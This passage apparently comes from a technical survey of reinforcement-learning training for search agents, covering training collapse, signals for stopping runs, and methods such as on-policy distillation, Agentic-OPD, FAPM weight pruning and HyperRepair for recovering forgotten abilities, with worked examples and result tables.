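All of these accounts describe good actions losing probability, but they disagree about the cause. The success of the remedies doesn't show which account is right, because the remedies overlap. SAPO's penalty on a token, −γ ln r, equals γ(ln π_old − ln π), the same quantity that LLDS penalizes. LLDS differs mainly in that it first checks whether the whole step became less likely and also covers attempts with zero advantage. A good result for either method therefore supports both explanations. A good result for CriticSearch is also ambiguous, because the credit from its second model is never negative and so also shifts the balance towards positive advantages, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

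Wu and colleagues found that LLDS prevented collapse in two models but scored about two points below CalibAdv in each. With Qwen2.5-3B, it never produced a usable agent. They think the penalty restricted exploration too much. Deng and colleagues had reported large gains with the same model on a different mix of training questions, so LLDS may be sensitive to the data or settings.

A developer could test the drift explanation by making only one update per batch, which keeps r equal to 1 at every update and rules out drift within a batch. If the run still collapsed, the collapse would need another explanation.

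### A controlled comparison of retrieval, reward and data

Zhao and colleagues compared four training methods in the same codebase. One used Search-R1's outcome reward, and the other three (GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO) also credited individual steps.

The document collection mattered more than the method. Restoring the missing Wikipedia documents for training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. When the researchers removed the questions that the old collection could not answer, the choice of collection changed accuracy by about one point or less.

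The plain outcome reward gave the best average in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format. IGPO varied most, from 49.1% with one model to 29.7% with another, which searched exactly once per question. Assigning credit more precisely therefore doesn't reliably produce a better agent, although it might still make collapse less likely.

More varied data made training steadier without raising the final score. Zhao and colleagues trained for about 700 steps in each run, going through 9,000 questions five times, 15,000 three times or 45,000 once. With each of the two smaller sets, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training. The best checkpoint often came in the first half.

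They also varied how stale the attempts became by making between 2 and 32 updates from each batch. As the number of updates rose, Search-R1's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 43.1% with Qwen3-8B but showed no consistent decline with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so drift seems to harm some models more than others. Allowing up to 32 searches instead of 4 also lowered Search-R1's accuracy with Qwen3-8B, to 43.3%.

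### Signals to log and when to stop

No single measurement detects every kind of breakdown. In Deng and colleagues' runs, response length and the number of searches barely changed before collapse, while in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* responses grew to over 1,000 tokens.

| Signal | What it warns of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of a fixed set of right attempts | Collapse in its early stages, while reward still rises | It can also fall because the agent has found better wordings |
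| Ratio r and share of clipped tokens | Drift from the model that wrote the attempts | The ratio is always 1 with one update per batch |
| Entropy | Garbled text, if it rises quickly | It falls again once the agent repeats itself |
| Gradient size | Collapse within the next few steps | It may stay normal until late |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Movement away from ordinary text | Useful learning raises it too |
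| Share of outputs with perplexity above 50 | Loss of coherent language | Fluent templates that ignore the question pass |
| Share of attempts with no search | An agent that answers from memory | It can stay flat before other kinds of collapse |
| Share of attempts with an answer, and accuracy among them | Missing answers or guessing | More answers can look like progress |
| Response length | Rambling that uses up the available space | Harder questions also need longer responses |
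| Accuracy on fixed validation questions | A decline that noise in the training reward hides | Infrequent tests can miss a sudden change |

Wu and colleagues define a run as collapsed if its reward, after coming within 2% of its peak, stays below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row. They applied this definition to finished runs. Developers can adapt it into a stopping rule during training by using the highest smoothed reward so far as the peak. If that is 0.50, the run should end after five consecutive steps below 0.40.

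This rule would react late to the agent that stopped searching. At step 300, the agent's validation accuracy was still 84% of its best. By step 400 it had fallen to 71%, but the agent had already stopped searching. A second rule could stop the run when the agent makes no search in more than, say, 10% of its attempts at questions that need one. That threshold is untested, and a developer should set it from the agent's normal behavior early in the run.

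Earlier signs are a reason to pause the run. If correct attempts have been losing probability for 20 steps, or entropy and gradient norm are rising together, the developer can save a checkpoint and read a few dozen attempts before continuing.

Wu et al. and Zhang et al. both evaluated the last checkpoint saved before a collapse. That checkpoint may already be damaged, because correct attempts can lose probability for 60 steps before the reward falls. It is safer to test several earlier checkpoints on validation questions, search queries and old abilities, and return to the best one. This requires frequent saving. If the developers of the Llama run that collapsed at step 40 had saved only every 100 steps, as the *MultiAgent-OPD* team did, they would have had no checkpoint to return to. Saving every 10 or 20 steps takes more storage but leaves more checkpoints for later repairs.

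A run restarted with the same settings may collapse again. Before restarting, the developer can lower the learning rate, make fewer updates per batch or add a penalty like those in LLDS and SAPO. The learning rate is a sensible first change, since Zhao and colleagues set a different one for each method to avoid collapse.

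## Recovering lost abilities after training

A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this discards whatever the agent learned afterwards. To keep the new skill, they can train the finished model a little more with an older model as its teacher, or edit its weights directly. These repairs can be quick, because a model's internal representations may remain after the behavior that depended on them is lost.

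### An older checkpoint as the teacher

In self-distillation during training, the teacher is a copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt. For repair, the teacher is a checkpoint from before the loss. If a search agent can no longer write programs, that is the starting model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the steps:

1. The student, which is the damaged model, writes a response to a prompt.
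2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of that response.
3. Each token's advantage is ln π_T − ln π, where π_T is the teacher's probability for the token and π the student's.
4. An ordinary RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Averaged over the student's own text, this advantage equals −KL(π‖π_T), so training makes the student more like the teacher. The method needs prompts, but not correct answers or any of the original training data.

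Suppose a user asks for a Python function, and the response can begin with only three tokens:

| First token | Damaged agent | Starting model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.90 | 0.01 | −4.50 |
| answer | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| def | 0.05 | 0.98 | +2.98 |

When the agent writes "search", the advantage is ln 0.01 − ln 0.90 = −4.50. Under plain gradient ascent, the update lowers the score of "search" by 4.50 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.45 times the learning rate. It raises the scores of "answer" and "def" equally, by 4.50 × 0.05 = 0.225 times the learning rate, even though the starting model would almost always write "def".

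In *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, Zhang (2026) describes this as a general weakness, because a penalty on one token doesn't specify what should replace it. The agent learns how the alternatives differ only when it happens to write one of them. Averaged over many attempts, the score of "def" rises about three times as fast as the score of "answer". Comparing the two models' probabilities for many tokens at each position gives this information on every attempt, but uses more memory.

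If the probability of "def" had fallen to one in a million, the agent would almost never write it and so would almost never get credit for it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that SFT can teach tokens the student no longer produces, while this kind of distillation mostly adjusts the student's choice among tokens it still produces. A badly damaged ability may therefore need a short stage of SFT on the starting model's answers before distillation.

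To test whether lost abilities could be restored, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. In some runs, the lab mixed in chat responses from the original model to protect the model's old behavior.

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
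| The 70% model after distillation from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points without reducing the model's knowledge of the company. But the chat data had already prevented most of the damage, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation could also restore the abilities of the model trained on documents alone.

A second teacher can help protect the new skill. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), the original model teaches on general prompts and the specialized model on prompts from its domain. For the search agent, the second teacher would be a frozen copy of the trained agent. The student starts identical to that copy, so its advantages on search questions are zero until the repair changes how it searches.

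*Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that if a model is repaired after training, developers don't need to find the right mix of general and specialized data beforehand. They still have to choose general prompts that cover what the model has lost.

### Repair stages in large models

Zhipu AI trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, with RL for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. According to *GLM-5* (2026), training for one goal after another can gradually wear away earlier skills. The last stage therefore uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and distills them into the model, using prompts from those stages. The teachers' scores replace GRPO's comparison between attempts, so the model needs only one attempt per prompt. The report's description of this stage doesn't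 give scores from before and after it, so the size of the recovery is unknown.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what needed repair in NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model. RL on tasks with checkable answers often shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics. RL for instruction following could make its replies less appealing to people, and training on human preferences could weaken its instruction following.

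Distillation came in the middle of the RL sequence and used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint from before any RL. The conversation teacher was a copy of that checkpoint trained on human preferences. The third teacher was a checkpoint from the RL stages the model had just completed. The table compares distillation with RL from the same starting checkpoint.

| Test | Before | After RL | After distillation |
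|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.9 | 91.0 (25 steps) | 92.0 (30 steps) |
| Difficult chat prompts (ArenaHard v2) | 71.5 | 80.7 (160 steps) | 85.5 (52 steps) |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard v2) | 40.6 | 71.2 (160 steps) | 71.0 (52 steps) |

Only the mathematics result is clearly a recovery, because there the student returned to the level of its own earlier checkpoint. That gain is small, because 2.1 points on a 30-question competition is less than one question. The conversation teacher had received preference training that the student had not, so the chat gains probably include new skill as well as recovered skill.

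Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pailitao-MMSearch*, also restored a commercial search model's language abilities through distillation. After training the model on Alibaba's shopping data, they used the original model as its teacher. They chose distillation partly because they had no access to the original training data. But their model searches by generating product codes, so its results provide little evidence about written queries.

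### Agentic-OPD: learning from discarded checkpoints

Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best validation score and ignore the rest. *Agentic-OPD* uses the ignored checkpoints as teachers to recover cases of the trained task that the model used to get right. It is not meant to recover held-out abilities such as programming.

Its main evidence of loss comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO to answer HotpotQA questions using a search tool. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps for 500 steps and tested all 100 on the same validation questions at temperature 0. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, while 4,553 questions (62% more) were solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints.

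The repair starts from the best checkpoint, which becomes the student. The first part of the method, Highest Coverage Next, picks a teacher by counting the validation questions that each old checkpoint solves and the student doesn't. Each question starts with a weight of 1. After a fixed number of training steps, the method tests the student again and updates the weights:

- A question the student now solves gets a weight of 0.
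- A question the student still fails, but the current teacher solves, gets a weight of 1.
- Any other question the student fails gains weight, up to a cap.

Suppose the student fails questions A, B and C, each with a weight of 1. Checkpoint 100 solves A and B, and checkpoint 300 solves C. Checkpoint 100 teaches first because the questions it solves have a total weight of 2, against 1 for checkpoint 300. If the student then learns A but not B, B keeps a weight of 1, while C might rise to 1.5, in which case checkpoint 300 teaches next. The process ends when no checkpoint solves any question that the student fails.

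A less accurate checkpoint can still be a useful teacher. In a run with Qwen3-4B, the most accurate checkpoint, from step 490, solved 57 of the questions that the repaired student failed. The checkpoint from step 250 solved 78 of those questions, although it was about two points less accurate overall.

The old checkpoint used as the teacher is worse than the student at many things, so the second part of the method, Locality-Aware Distillation, restricts what the student learns from it. The student and teacher each attempt every training question several times. The method keeps only the questions on which the teacher succeeds more often than the student, and from those it keeps only the student's failed attempts. It then computes the loss only on the tokens the student wrote. At each of these positions, it compares the two models' probabilities for the student's most likely tokens, which reduces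 the problem of penalizing a token without indicating what should replace it.

These filters discard a lot of text. If one student attempt in ten passes, filling a batch of 512 takes 5,120 attempts by the student and another 5,120 by the teacher.

The table shows average exact-match accuracy over seven search test sets.

| Model | Before RL | After GRPO | After Agentic-OPD | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
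| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 47.8% | 50.4% | 2.6 points |

The method also raised average scores in shopping, household tasks, simulated science and mathematics with a code tool. However, the 3B model lost 1.5 points on one of the seven search sets. The filters mattered more than the choice of teacher. On HotpotQA, the full method scored 37.9%, compared with 36.1% with randomly chosen teachers, 35.3% without the filters and 34.8% for GRPO.

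### Forgetting or chance variation

A model that forgot nothing could produce counts close to 2,808 and 4,553, even though the difference between them suggests severe forgetting. For example, a model might always solve 2,700 of the questions and have a 5% chance, at every checkpoint, of solving each of another 2,100. Its final checkpoint would solve about 2,700 + 105 = 2,805 questions. Each of the 2,100 would have an 88% chance of being solved at three or more of the 100 checkpoints, so about 2,700 + 1,850 = 4,550 questions would pass the three-checkpoint test.

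Even at temperature 0, small changes in the weights can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Neighboring checkpoints are also very similar, so three successes may come from a single lucky stretch of training.

*Agentic-OPD* also reports that the gap widened as training continued. The number of questions that at least one checkpoint has solved cannot fall, so the gap has to widen once accuracy levels off, whether or not the model forgets.

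A stricter count would include only lasting changes. If 15 of 20 neighboring checkpoints solved a question early in training, but at most two of the last 20 did, that is much better evidence of forgetting. A question with a constant 5% success rate would almost never produce that pattern by chance.

The paper's question-by-question analysis of the repair has a similar weakness. On 2,000 validation questions, the Qwen3-4B student gained 60 correct answers and lost 45. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The researchers had also picked the checkpoint that did best on these same questions.

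The gains on the test sets are stronger evidence that the method works, since most of those sets contain thousands of questions. But they don't prove that the student had forgotten anything, because a combination of several imperfect models often outperforms each of them even when none has lost an ability.

### Averaging and pruning the weights

A developer with both the starting model and the trained one can repair the second without any training. The simplest way is to average them:

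W = (1 − α) W₀ + α W₁,

where W₀ is a weight in the starting model, W₁ the same weight after training, and α the share given to the trained model. WiSE-FT, a method from 2021, works this way.

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, compared it with their own method, FAPM. FAPM resets 90% of the weights to their starting values and keeps the change in the other 10%. To choose which changes to keep, it scores each one:

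S = |Δ| − m |Δ|/|W₀| = |Δ| (1 − m/|W₀|),

where Δ is the change and m is the average size of the starting weights in the same matrix. Large changes score well only if the starting weight was large too. With m = 0.02, a change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.04 scores 0.0005, while a change of 0.002 to a weight of 0.01 scores −0.002. FAPM would reset the second weight first, even though it changed more.

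These results are for Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average score on four general tests, including mathematics and programming.

| Version | Judging whether one sentence implies another | Answering questions (WikiQA) | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.9 / 62.0 | 91.3 / 62.0 | 55.2 / 62.0 |
| Full SFT | 89.0 / 14.0 | 96.6 / 12.4 | 63.6 / 45.0 |
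| Average with the starting model | 88.9 / 43.3 | 95.8 / 12.6 | 64.7 / 53.8 |
| FAPM | 89.7 / 62.4 | 96.4 / 62.9 | 64.3 / 61.7 |

Averaging recovered about half of the loss on the medical task and almost none on WikiQA. A smaller α might have recovered more but weakened the new skill somewhat. FAPM restored nearly all of the lost performance, and over eight tasks it lowered the average new-task score only from 0.816 to 0.814.

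Such complete recovery suggests that the forgetting was spurious, as in the experiment with invented biographies. After SFT on the first two tasks, the models solved no programming problems, perhaps because they gave the new kind of answer to every prompt.

Huang and colleagues report conflicting results for keeping the largest 10% of changes without considering the starting weights, so the value of the scoring formula is uncertain. For WikiQA, one table gives a general average of 12.9%, which would make the formula essential, while another gives 62.1%, which would make it almost irrelevant.

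FAPM also needs to reset a much smaller share of the changes when a model is fine-tuned with LoRA. Resetting 90% of a LoRA model's changes cut its reading comprehension score from 64.8 to 45.6. Resetting 3% cut it only to 64.4 and raised the general average from 59.5 to 62.0. Huang and colleagues suspect that LoRA's small matrices contain fewer changes that a model can do without.

Developers can also average checkpoints from a single RL run. In the *Agentic-OPD* experiments, the simplest average raised HotpotQA accuracy from 34.8% to 35.1%, and the best merging method that needed no further training reached 36.2%. This 1.4-point gain is less than half the gain from distillation, but merging takes almost no computation.

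### HyperRepair: a correction that switches on when needed

An edit to the weights affects every prompt, including those from the task the model was trained for. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, instead leave the trained model alone and attach a small side network, with about 0.13% as many parameters. Just before the output layer, it adds a correction:

h′ = h + λ(x) c,

where h is the model's internal state, c is the correction and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the new task. For the search agent, it should open for a request for Python code and stay closed for a question about the Opera House.

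Training a side network takes labeled examples of general tasks. To avoid training one for every model, Tang and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates side networks. Its input is a summary of how a fine-tuned model's internal activity differs from the starting model's on 150 general prompts. They trained it on nine LoRA models that shared a starting model, then used it to repair three models trained on other tasks. Each repair took less than a minute on one GPU.

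The repaired models reached 93.4% of the starting models' general score and kept 99.5% of their new skill. Before the repair, they were at about 82% of the starting models' general score, so the repair recovered roughly three fifths of the loss. The table averages the three repaired models of each type.

| Model and test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
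| Qwen2.5-7B, all 15 general tests | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 51.4 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all 15 general tests | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | 54.7 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 8.5 | 19.3 |

The repaired Qwen models did much better on science questions than the starting model had, so part of the improvement is new learning. The side networks had trained on examples from the same benchmarks. The science gains raise the average, which makes it harder to see how much programming ability was still missing.

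Tang and colleagues also tested FAPM on these LoRA models. It raised the general average to 57.0 for Qwen but only to 46.6 for Llama, about a point above the damaged models. This is far short of the near-complete recovery reported in the FAPM paper, possibly in part because FAPM is sensitive to its settings under LoRA.

A developer with one damaged agent probably doesn't need the hypernetwork. Giving every Qwen model the same side network lowered the general average by only 2.2 points, and training a side network directly for one model takes 1,500 steps. Nobody has tried either approach on a multi-step agent.

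### Queries and other text after a repair

None of these studies measured the quality of search queries. *Agentic-OPD* scored its search agents only by whether the final answer matched exactly. It includes two search attempts made after the repair, both with readable queries. In one, the agent confuses a film character called Slipknot with the band of that name, then searches for "Who directed the film Officer Downe starring Adam Beach", although no result had linked the actor to that film. Without matching examples from before the repair, these two can't show whether the queries changed.

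For other kinds of text, the closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' creative writing score, which measures how much a judge likes the model's replies. HyperRepair and FAPM had their models write programs and solve mathematics problems, but checked only whether the results were correct.

Repair methods probably differ in how they affect search queries. If the starting model is also the teacher on search questions, the repair will discourage useful new habits along with odd ones. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of the query "Sydney Opera House architect" from 0.05 to 0.60. The query's total advantage would be ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.48, however well it works. Averaging the weights could also bring back some of the old queries, since it can't be limited to other prompts. HyperRepair should leave the queries as they are, including any faults, because its gate stays closed on search questions.
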